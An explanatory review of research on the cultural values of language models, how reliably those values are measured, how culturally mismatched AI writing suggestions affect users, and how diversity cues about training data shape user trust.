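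Small choices can change such a result. Hofstede's formulas multiply each question's average by 25, 35 or 40, so a shift of half a step in the average answer to one question moves a score by 12.5 to 20 points. Changing the constant *C* from 50 to 20 would give the model in the example a power distance score of 50, exactly 40 points from both countries. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50, which is reasonable but not based on anything about the model.

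A model can also match a country's values by accident if it gives middling answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asked models to represent many countries and found that the scores for every country clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension. Such a model will seem to represent a country well if the people there also score near the middle, even if its training data contained almost nothing about them.

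### American and Chinese models

Luther and Brown compared eight models with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They named no culture in the instructions, so the results reflect each model's default. They call alignment strong when the total distance is up to 90 points, or 15 per dimension, and soft when it is up to 120.

| Model | Nearest of the six countries | Total distance |
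|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 107.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114.2 |
| Mistral Large | None within 120 | – |

Five of the eight models were closest to the United States, including both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China was the furthest of the six countries from DeepSeek's models, at an average distance of more than 40 points per dimension. Because the comparison covered only six countries, a model closest to the United States might be even closer to a country that was not included, such as Australia or the Netherlands. Although Meta developed Llama in the United States, the model aligned strongly with Iran, India and France at once, so a short distance on six scales may not mean that a model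 closely resembles a country's culture.

A companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), compared six models with only the United States and China. WEIRD describes people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who supply most of the data in psychology. In English, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.3. Both models stayed closer to the United States than to China when Luther and Brown asked the questions in Chinese. GPT-4, however, was closer to China even in English, and GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with China when the questions were in Chinese.

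Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much the distances vary. DeepSeek-V3 was 97 points from the United States in one and 69 in the other, while DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 52 to 76, so the model closer to the United States changed. Both models were closer to the United States than to China in both studies. To get the models to reply, Luther and Brown changed the companion study's questions from what "you" feel to what "the average person" feels. The answers may therefore describe the person a model treats as typical, which is a kind of cultural default but not quite the same as the model's own values.

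In February 2026, Negru and colleagues concluded instead that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo. Each statement counted towards one or more of Hofstede's six dimensions. For example, the American models tended to agree that employers should not be allowed to offer unpaid internships, which lowered their score for power distance, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do, which would happen one time in 64 if each direction were a coin toss.

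But this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. If two groups agreed on 95 out of 100 statements, comparing only the other five would make them look like opposites. Across all the statements about individualism, on a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4.1 scored 0.15 in English, and DeepSeek and Qwen each scored 0.13 in Chinese. These scores are almost identical, although people often expect the two countries to differ most on individualism.

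The full set of statements also shows more agreement between the two teams. Negru and colleagues found that DeepSeek, on its own, resembled the American models on power distance. It also had the highest score of the four models for indulgence, the readiness to enjoy life, on which Chinese people score low. This fits Luther and Brown's finding. Qwen's answers followed the Chinese pattern on every dimension, but Luther and Brown didn't test Qwen. Much of the apparent conflict may be due to which Chinese models each team chose.

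The teams also asked different questions, so they could both be right. Luther and Brown asked which country a model is closest to, while Negru and colleagues asked how two groups of models differ. Suppose Americans score 90 on some dimension and Chinese people 20, while American models score 85 and Chinese models 75. Every model is then closer to the United States than to China, but the Chinese models are still closer to China than the American models are.

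There are further reasons for caution about the debate statements. The four models that took the test had also helped decide which dimension each statement belonged to. Human checkers confirmed about 95% of a sample of those labels, but the checkers came from the United States and Europe. No Chinese speaker checked the machine translations.

Other evidence suggests that a developer's location is a poor guide to its model's preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. On the subjective questions, a French model (Mistral), a Chinese one (Qwen) and an American one (Claude) all leaned towards countries of the Global South. This doesn't contradict Luther and Brown, because favouring a country's culture is different from sharing its values, but it makes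 it harder to argue that models simply reflect where they were developed.

### Whether the measurements are reliable

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that models' survey answers often depend on how the questions are presented. They asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They varied only the order of the options (from "very important" to "not at all important", or the reverse) and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human answers typically varied by about 0.11 across countries, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

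The models' preferences also changed with the prompt when they didn't have to state any values. Khan and colleagues had them rate job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or collectivist, or more indulgent or restrained. Telling a model to give its reasons before its rating significantly changed its preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country, but their experiment offered two options and no way to decline. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking of countries when they also forced a choice. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. This result undermines the claim that the ranking is a deep and fixed feature of the model. The forced answers are still informative, because a model that stays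 neutral when it can might favour some countries in a task that requires a choice.

Wording effects of this sort also appear in older models. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a thesis on evaluating AI, reports that Google's PaLM gives different answers about religion depending on whether it is asked how "important" or how "unimportant" religion is.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, worked out how much of the variation is noise. They put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese ones. They repeated the questions with different random seeds, and with 30 versions of the instructions that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they calculated

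noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

Suppose a model's answers to a question vary by 0.5 points between repeats and 1.0 between wordings, while the 12 models' average answers vary by 1.2. The noise adds up to 1.5 points, so the ratio of noise to variation between models is 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences the researchers want to interpret. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could measure.

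Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which plots countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one under 25 of 29 alternative wordings.

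Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place two models on the map because the models refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Post-training often teaches models to avoid contested topics, which are the ones that best distinguish one culture from another.

A survey leaves out the task a model is doing, however well it is worded. Trhlik and colleagues placed their comparisons of countries inside tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and this changed the models' choices far more than rephrasing the question did. All five models shifted towards the Global South when they wrote the video script, and towards the Global North when they were asked the question on its own. Most audits only ask questions on their own, so they may make models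 seem to favour rich countries more than they do in use.

### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding about values is that models as a group lean Western. The ten models Nguyen and Ahmad could place were all in the self-expression half of the map, whether they came from the United States, Europe or China. Their average position was within 0.4 units of the one Tao and colleagues reported for OpenAI's models in 2024.

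The models can share a lean even though much of the data is noise, because the noise-to-signal ratio compares noise with the differences between models. If 12 models give similar answers, even slight noise will hide the differences among them, although all 12 may be far from Egypt's answers. The noise therefore casts more doubt on rankings of models than on the lean they share. Nguyen and Ahmad are more cautious, and suggest that the lean may partly come from the survey, because they asked everything in English. The lean is also an average over many questions, so it may not hold for each one. On the question in Johnson's benchmark about having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Dutch.

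The evidence doesn't establish a model's exact cultural position. DeepSeek's results in three separate analyses also count against the general claim that models hold their developers' national values.

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) accept that models' absolute scores shift with the setting, but argue that the ranking of the models is stable enough to be useful. Their test has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, and three experts screened them. In each scenario, one action is more secular, or gives more weight to personal choice and equality, and a model's score is how often it picks that action. The study tested twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from Russia.

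On average, the models picked the more secular or liberal action 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour, but 57% when they acted on a user's behalf. The models' ranking on these scores was much more consistent than chance would predict across roles, topics, English and Russian, and levels of randomness in the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role. Rankings in the middle were less stable, and one Russian model moved from 19th place to 4th when its role changed.

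This answers only part of the criticism. Didenko and colleagues didn't reword the scenarios, a change that caused much trouble in other studies, and they always presented the two actions in the same order. The secular or liberal action came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could classify the options automatically. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore rank as liberal regardless of the scenarios' content. The team found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but didn't record the pilot's size, and plans to repeat the test with the options swapped.

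Gaps in factual knowledge and social norms are easier to verify because native speakers can identify wrong answers. The size of the gap still depends on the setting. DeepSeek V3 trailed native Persian speakers on taarof by 45 points when the scenes were in English and by 13 when they were in Persian.

A stable survey result may also be a poor guide to what a model does. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of eliciting a model's values and found that the results matched its behaviour only weakly. Didenko and colleagues put the correlations in that line of work at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, and some were negative. A researcher who wants to know how a model advises families in Cairo therefore needs to test the advice itself.

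## How cultural gaps affect usefulness

Usefulness is how well a system helps people do what they set out to do, so a cultural gap makes a model less useful only when it interferes with a person's task. A chatbot that knows nothing about taarof, the Iranian etiquette of ritual politeness, can help a student in Tehran with a proof just as well, but its advice on declining a professor's invitation may lead her to cause offence. Usefulness and trust don't always go together, since someone can find a chatbot useful while checking every answer, or trust one that wastes her time.

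A clean test of whether cultural fit increases usefulness would randomly assign people to one of two equally capable systems, one better suited to their culture, and compare what they got done. An experiment with Indian and American writers instead gave both groups the same system.

### Writing with AI suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. All had lived in only one country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with GPT-4o. Whenever these writers paused, the model suggested up to ten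 words, which they could accept with the tab key. The rest wrote without suggestions.

GPT-4o's suggestions leaned Western. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and always Christmas for a festival. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity it suggested. If poor cultural fit slows people down, the Americans should have saved more time than the Indians.

| | Average time per text without AI | With AI | Saved |
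|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 99 seconds (35%) |
| Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 71 seconds (30%) |

The Indians saved slightly more time than the Americans, though a difference of this size could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from 85 seconds more to 30 seconds less, so the experiment can't rule out a modest American advantage, but it shows no sign of one.

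The paper's abstract nevertheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans. That conclusion comes from a different measure:

productivity per suggestion = (words written ÷ seconds taken) ÷ suggestions accepted

The Indian participants' lower score doesn't show that each suggestion helped them less. The score is writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted, so it falls when people accept more suggestions without writing faster. If an American and an Indian each write 60 words in 150 seconds, or 0.4 words per second, and the American accepts four suggestions and the Indian five, the American scores 0.10 and the Indian 0.08. In the experiment, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19%. The score also depends on how fast people type their own words, and the Indians were slower even without AI.

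Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the suggestions required more effort from Indians, who altered at least one in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. This gap of four percentage points is weak evidence. The team tested it by drawing 100 random samples from the same texts and treating them as independent observations, which can make even a small difference look certain.

### What the suggestions changed

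The texts themselves provide stronger evidence of a cultural loss. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess from a text whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right for 90.6% of texts written alone and 83.5% of those written with AI. On the leave emails, which contain few names of dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI.

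To check whether the two groups had moved equally towards each other, the team compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. With AI, the Indians' texts moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, while the Americans' texts moved 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian writing. Both shifts are small, and AI also made the texts within each country more alike. In this experiment, AI therefore reduced variety in general, as well as shifting Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse.

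These comparisons rely on a score for how similar two texts are, calculated from lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Such scores can mislead when texts differ in length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and found that, with one common method, the longer versions looked more alike. Length probably doesn't explain the result here, because the texts were about equally long in all four groups.

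Most Indian participants kept their own subjects when they wrote with AI, but their texts tended to lose detail. Christmas was the topic of 3 of the 24 festival texts that Indians wrote alone and 5 of the 36 they wrote with AI. One person writing alone about Diwali mentioned the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the worship of cows. Another, writing with GPT-4o, accurately described lights, sweets, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth, but much of that description would also fit Christmas.

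This may have made the texts less useful, depending on their purpose, which the experiment could not capture. Participants earned a flat $2 and had to write at least 50 words, so they had good reason to accept any phrase that helped them reach the minimum. Someone describing Diwali for a family newsletter might have rejected the same phrases.

### Newer models and workplace email

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that varied the cultural fit itself. The researchers asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language, one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. Participants wrote their first email without a draft. For the other two they could call up a draft, once in a direct style and once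 in an indirect, apologetic one. The researchers produced the drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the direct request for leave, the employee writes that missing a friend's wedding "is truly not an option for me". In the indirect version, the employee apologises several times and humbly asks for permission.

Without AI, the Japanese participants wrote more indirectly than the Americans, with more apologies and politer requests. Both groups shifted towards the style of the AI drafts. Japanese writers shifted most when the draft was direct, and Americans when it was indirect, so the effect doesn't depend on the AI being Western.

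Badly fitting drafts shifted people's writing more partly because those people's natural style was further from the draft, so they would have moved the most even if everyone had sent the drafts unchanged. Sakai and colleagues also picked the drafts that contrasted most strongly, so shifts in everyday use may be smaller. All three models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee who writes in Japanese already gets some of the fit she needs.

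This experiment shows that drafts from newer models can still change people's style. It is not a replication of the Indian experiment, because it used whole drafts rather than short phrases and compared a different pair of countries. The Japanese participants followed drafts written in Japanese, which makes it less likely that the Indians followed the earlier suggestions only because English was not their first language. No real supervisor read the emails, so we don't know whether anyone would have been refused leave for using the wrong style.

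### Health, farming and education

Developers have adapted AI to local conditions in fields where a bad answer can do harm. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight free services in health, farming, education and law, which together cover seven countries and 18 languages. VetBot, an agricultural chatbot in India, had fewer than 500 users, while PROMPTS, a health service in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, reached about 350,000 women by text message.

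The people behind these services said that, besides handling language, they needed data that local communities had helped to build, specialists to define correct answers in medicine or farming, and staff to check the systems' output. They also had to account for users who could not read well and tasks that needed a quick reply. Support from institutions such as schools or health services determined whether a project grew beyond a pilot. Dennison and colleagues conclude that this human work mattered more to safe and effective results than technical skill alone.

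One Laptop per Child, an earlier technology programme that supplied cheap laptops to schoolchildren in poorer countries, often disappointed because teachers had no training, the curriculum had not changed and some schools lacked electricity. Translating the software would have solved none of these problems.

The study can't show how much each adaptation helped. Its evidence comes from interviews with ten developers and seven subject specialists, rather than with users, and it has no comparison group. It also includes only services that were already running, so it would exclude any project that adapted its system just as carefully but failed. Two of the four authors had helped to build three of the services, although a colleague with fewer ties to the participants carried out the interviews.

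Schools in Pakistan do not teach sexual and reproductive health, and many young women learn about menstruation from relatives, who may tell them not to bathe or to avoid certain foods. *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study in which researchers held workshops with 30 women at a college in Lahore, then built a chatbot based on what the women asked for. The chatbot understood Urdu typed in Latin letters, an everyday practice known as Roman Urdu, and ran on WhatsApp because the women relied on cheap data packages for social media. Its answers came from material that gynaecologists had selected.

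Thirteen women used the chatbot for two weeks and sent 403 messages, about two a day each. They asked questions they had been reluctant to raise with family or friends, challenged taboos, and came to see pain as a legitimate health concern, even when others had dismissed it as normal. The chatbot handled local health beliefs less well, even though its makers had designed it for these women.

The participants often checked the chatbot's answers with other people or on Google. They evidently found it useful without trusting every answer, which is sensible with medical advice and a good reason to measure usefulness and trust separately.

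Shahnawaz and colleagues did not give other women an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Some of the benefit may have come from being able to ask an embarrassing question in private, which any chatbot would allow. Their chatbot also combined Roman Urdu, WhatsApp and the gynaecologists' material. If most of the benefit came from the gynaecologists' material, the result would show the value of medical accuracy more than cultural fit. If it came from using WhatsApp, the result would have more to do with the price of data.

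Comparing versions of a system can help to separate such causes. *Can Virtual Agents Care?* (Truong, Mach and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a wellbeing assistant with 11 students in Vietnam and 10 in Australia. One was a plain language model, and the other could also remember earlier conversations and look things up, including health guidance from both countries. Nineteen of the 21 students preferred the second version, and they found it more coherent, accurate and understanding. The gains were similar in both countries. One Vietnamese student liked that it remembered her degree and hobbies, which is knowledge of a person more than of a culture. Despite the strong preference for the second version, the students' ratings of how effective the two versions were, 3.79 and 3.57 out of 5, were close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

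### What users say they want

Surveys suggest that many people would welcome a better cultural fit. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built Re3Culture, a dataset on values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which they describe in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* While building it, they asked participants, "How necessary is it to align large language models with culture?" More than 80% said it was at least "somewhat necessary". The dataset has 924 participants, 342 of them from Singapore, but the paper gives no separate sample size for the survey and pools the answers from all four countries.

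The wording makes a high figure likely because three of the four possible answers ("somewhat necessary", "very necessary" and "highly necessary") count towards the 80%. The only other option was "not necessary at all". The same questionnaire asked respondents which culture they and their families identified with, which may have made them think about culture. They had also signed up for a paid project about cultural values.

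Yao and colleagues report that expected future use was higher than current use for problem solving, ethical questions, emotional support and casual chat, often by around 30% or more. But the question about the future asked how much help people would like or need, while the one about the present asked what they usually did, so the gap may partly reflect a general difference between what people want to do and what they do. Respondents' reasons for avoiding AI for these purposes included its unreliability, its lack of knowledge about them personally, and a mismatch with their culture or values.

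Most respondents also said, in their own words, that they would be more willing to use language models for these purposes if the models fitted their cultural values better. This is weak evidence about what they would later do, because the survey question included a benefit but no possible drawbacks, such as the model being slower, more expensive or worse at mathematics. A respondent in Seoul can sincerely answer yes and then keep using her old chatbot out of habit, because her employer pays for it, or because the improvement is too slight to notice. A company could learn more by giving a random half of its Korean users the better-fitting model without announcing it, and comparing how often each half came back over the next few months.

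Cohere's survey is more specific about where cultural fit matters, though Cohere is itself an AI developer. In the survey, 38% of respondents scored AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. When asked which tasks they would like to use AI for but avoided because it lacked cultural awareness, their top answers were creative writing, translation and writing messages to other people. Because the question assumed that people avoided AI for cultural reasons, it can't show how often culture was the real obstacle. Still, the answers are plausible given the email experiment, since a message can fail because of its tone alone.

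### Users who choose English

Some respondents in the same survey put the quality of answers ahead of cultural fit. According to Cohere, those who switched out of their main language to use AI did so mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers. AI that fit users' culture poorly was also useful in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o suggested pizza and Christmas to Indian writers but still cut their writing time by about a third.

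Such choices show that many users currently put competence ahead of language, though language may still matter to them. If a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 75% in Hindi, a Hindi speaker who picks English values the comfort of her own language at less than 15 percentage points of accuracy. If a better model narrowed the gap to three points, she might well go back to Hindi. Similarly, someone who prefers a global model to a local one is comparing the two as they are now, and her choice may change when either improves.

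Competence and cultural fit also overlap. One of Cohere's respondents asked in Kajkavian, a variety of Croatian, whether tram number eleven was running, and could not get an answer. Questions in English about a Toronto subway line worked even when they used the line's local nicknames. A chatbot that can't handle the Croatian question is both a poor cultural fit and bad at the task, because cultural knowledge is part of competence for questions about local life. A developer who adds that knowledge improves both. The trade-off is instead between competence and the language or manner of an answer.

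How much cultural gaps matter to a user depends on the task. Many of Cohere's respondents worked in technology, and they used AI most often to write code, which has little cultural content. When manners matter, switching to English can make the results worse. In role-plays of taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness, every model did worse in English. An Iranian engineer might therefore use English to debug her program but Persian to get help writing to her father-in-law.

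She can do this only because she knows both languages. Most of Cohere's respondents were fully fluent in English, so their habits are weak evidence of how less fluent people behave. FarmerChat, one of the services that Dennison and colleagues studied, works in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, among other languages. A farmer who speaks only Amharic can't switch to English for a more accurate answer, because he wouldn't understand it.

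## What happens when users are told the data are diverse

Few users will ever see a better-fitting answer next to a worse one, but a developer can tell them how it made the model. If a chatbot's welcome page says that people from 80 countries helped to train it, a user in Dakar might trust it more because of this diversity cue, before seeing any of its answers.

Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar, two communication researchers, have run three studies on how information about the data's diversity affects users' trust. In Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, Chen says she became interested in the subject because AI systems had failed to recognise her face and speech, probably because she is an Asian woman. She often realised that a system was biased only after it had failed her, and wondered how developers could tell users sooner.

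### From varied data to expected fairness

Chen and Sundar's explanation starts from the representativeness heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. For example, they think a shy, tidy man is probably a librarian, even though there are many more farmers than librarians.

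Users can apply the same shortcut to training data. A user sees that the data include people of several races and so resemble the public. Without seeing any of the system's results, she concludes that it will treat the public fairly, and so she trusts it.

Users can reasonably expect diverse training data to improve a system, but such data can still produce a biased one. Image-recognition models trained on pictures from around the world got better at recognizing foreign landmarks. But suppose a developer trains a program to read emotions from 5,000 white faces, all smiling, and 5,000 Black faces, all sad. The program can learn to associate Black faces with sadness even though the collection is balanced by race.

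### Diversity cues and requests for feedback

Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, tested the shortcut in an experiment with 597 people. They varied four things:

- whether the training data showed racial diversity
- whether the people who labelled the data had racially diverse backgrounds
- whether the AI's results were racially biased
- whether the system invited feedback from users

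Before using the system, participants saw the information about data and labellers on a model card, a short description of a system and how its developers made it. The AI sorted inputs into categories, and participants gave feedback by saying whether they agreed with its classifications.

Diversity in either the data or the labellers' backgrounds triggered the representativeness heuristic, which was linked to higher expectations of fairness and more trust. In an earlier abstract, Chen and Sundar report that people also expected the AI to be more accurate. In another paper, they summarise this research as showing that expecting fairness could be linked to higher trust even among people who then saw biased results.

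Participants were assigned cues at random, so the cues can explain why some took the shortcut. The later steps are less certain because researchers can't randomly assign an expectation of fairness. Someone who already likes AI may both read a model card charitably and trust the system, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The result for labellers is more surprising, because a racially mixed team could still be labelling only white faces, and the system might then work badly for everyone else. A developer could therefore earn some trust by describing its staff, without changing the data.

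Inviting feedback gave people a stronger sense of agency, which was associated with more willingness to rely on the AI. But when the results were unbiased, White participants found the system less usable if it asked for their opinion. Elon University reports that people were also less inclined to adopt it, most clearly among White users. Chen had expected feedback to help most when the AI was biased, because users would hope their corrections would improve it, but it made no significant difference to their willingness to use a biased system.

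These findings are compatible if feedback affects trust in two ways at once. Suppose it adds 0.3 points by giving people more control and subtracts 0.5 by making the system seem less useful. Trust then falls by 0.2 points overall, even though having more control raises it. The detailed pattern is still uncertain because the groups are small. Four factors with two settings each make 16 versions of the system, with about 37 people per version and fewer once the researchers separate them by race.

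### Good labels and biased results

In another experiment, reported in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (2023), Chen and Sundar used the accuracy of the labels as the cue instead of diversity. They showed 430 people a mock-up called Emotion Reader, which supposedly recognised facial expressions. Participants first saw a sample of its training data, which showed happy and sad faces with labels. About half of them saw only correct labels. For the others, half the labels were wrong, so some smiling faces were labelled "sad".

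Some participants then went straight to the questions about trust. The rest first saw how the system classified two Black and two White people. In one version it classified all four correctly, and in the other it classified only the two White people correctly.

Correct labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. To estimate how much trust this produced, Chen and Sundar in effect multiplied two numbers:

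effect on trust through credibility = effect of labels on credibility × difference in trust per point of credibility

The effect on cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, was 3.15 × 0.21 = 0.66 points. The effect was about 1.5 points for affective trust, an emotional bond with the system, and 2 points for behavioural trust, a willingness to act on its judgements. Behavioural trust was measured by questionnaire, so it is not the same as reliance.

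The table gives the estimated cognitive trust, out of 7, of people who found the training data more or less credible.

| Results that participants saw | Low credibility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Correct for everyone | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Correct only for White people | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Opinions of the training data most affected how competent people thought the system was when they had seen no results, making a difference of 2.25 points. Among people who had seen four examples, in which the system failed on both Black faces, the difference was only 0.13 points.

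The other two kinds of trust held up better. Even after seeing biased results, people who found the data credible felt warmer towards the system and were more willing to follow its judgement. Chen and Sundar suggest that some may have dismissed the errors as a one-time mistake. The questionnaire may also have contributed to the difference, because the score for cognitive trust came entirely from negatively worded statements and may have been more sensitive to suspicion than the other two.

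Every participant saw either good labels or very bad ones, so the experiment can't show whether good labels raised trust or bad ones lowered it. Most real datasets have labels somewhere between the two. Some participants also labelled three faces themselves, which made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, inviting users to help build a system may not make them trust its data more, though the glaring errors in the bad labels could have hidden a small effect.

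### Racial skew that most people missed

Readers of a model card learn from it that the data are diverse. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) examined whether people notice a lack of diversity on their own. Across three experiments, 769 people looked at versions of a system for recognising facial expressions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that the happy faces in the first experiment were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, while the second experiment included training data with only white faces. The third combined these cases with their opposites and a version in which race and emotion were unrelated.

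When the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most participants reported no bias. They judged the system by its results, and saw bias once it misread Black faces while reading white ones correctly. Chen says people who see biased results ignore the training data.

In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They may have been responding more to an unflattering picture of their own group than to skewed data in general. Data that left Black people out altogether seem to have alarmed them less. If the same is true of culture, an Egyptian user might object to training data that caricature Egyptians but overlook data that hardly mention them.

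"Most people missed the skew" may be slightly too strong. Participants were asked how the system treats people, so they could have noticed that every sad face was Black without realising that this would affect the results. Either way, showing them the pictures did not alert them to the problem.

### Why a sentence can work better than the evidence

The three studies are consistent if users' judgments depend on how much work they have to do. When a model card describes the data as diverse, users don't have to count for themselves. They need only one picture to see that a smiling face labeled "sad" is wrong. To notice racial skew, they have to look at many pictures and sort them in their heads by race and emotion. Results are easy to judge when the face and the AI's answer appear side by side.

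Other experiments support parts of this account. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) had people choose between an investment model that gave men and women the same return and one that paid more on average but favoured one gender. In the experiment on warnings, 209 people saw bar charts of the returns, sometimes with the sentence "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one model.

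| Warning | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased model (true) | 54.2% |
| On the fair model (false) | 25.4% |

The false warning pushed people away from the fair model even though the chart beside it showed equal returns. A false reassurance might be as effective, but Gaba and colleagues didn't test one.

True information can also mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy was less impressive than it sounds. The team gave 83 people eight candidates to assess, with varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail about the model.

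People who saw all the detail, including short profiles of similar candidates from the training data, gave the model an average trust score of 25.3, and those who saw the least gave it 16.8. When the model was wrong, people with all the detail followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. Nobody in any group worked out exactly how the model made its decisions, and the detail made people less likely to mention race or gender as a problem. Because the most detailed version added several kinds of information at once, the effect of the training-data profiles alone is unknown.

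*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust in government projects. Their existing views on privacy, government and AI mattered more. Chen and Sundar may have found an effect because a statement about who is in the data is more specific than a promise to be ethical. Their participants were also judging an unfamiliar prototype, whereas the Belgians already had opinions about their government.

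### From faces to chatbots

Chen and Sundar's research covers Americans' reactions to race, so applying it to culture elsewhere takes some guesswork. Race is often visible in a photograph, but a reader can't tell from a web page whether a Nigerian wrote it. In the 2023 experiment, 79.5% of participants were White and only about 33 people were Black, too few to show much about how the group the system failed would respond. Participants also had nothing to lose if Emotion Reader misread a stranger's face, so their answers may not predict how someone who needs legal advice would react.

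Users may find it harder to judge a chatbot by its results than a system that reads faces. Anyone can see the mistake when a system labels a smiling woman as sad, but only a user who knows *taarof*, Iran's ritual politeness, can see that a chatbot is wrong to advise accepting a taxi driver's offer of a free ride. A British tourist in Tehran who had read that the chatbot learned from Iranian sources might go on trusting it after getting this advice.

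*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a related kind of disclosure. It used an AI interviewer to collect people's personal experiences of policy issues, then displayed them alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust and made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions they disagreed with. Knowing whose experiences fed into a decision may therefore help people accept it. But participants could read what others had said, which gave them much more information than a statement that the data are diverse, and they were judging a collective decision rather than a chatbot's answer.

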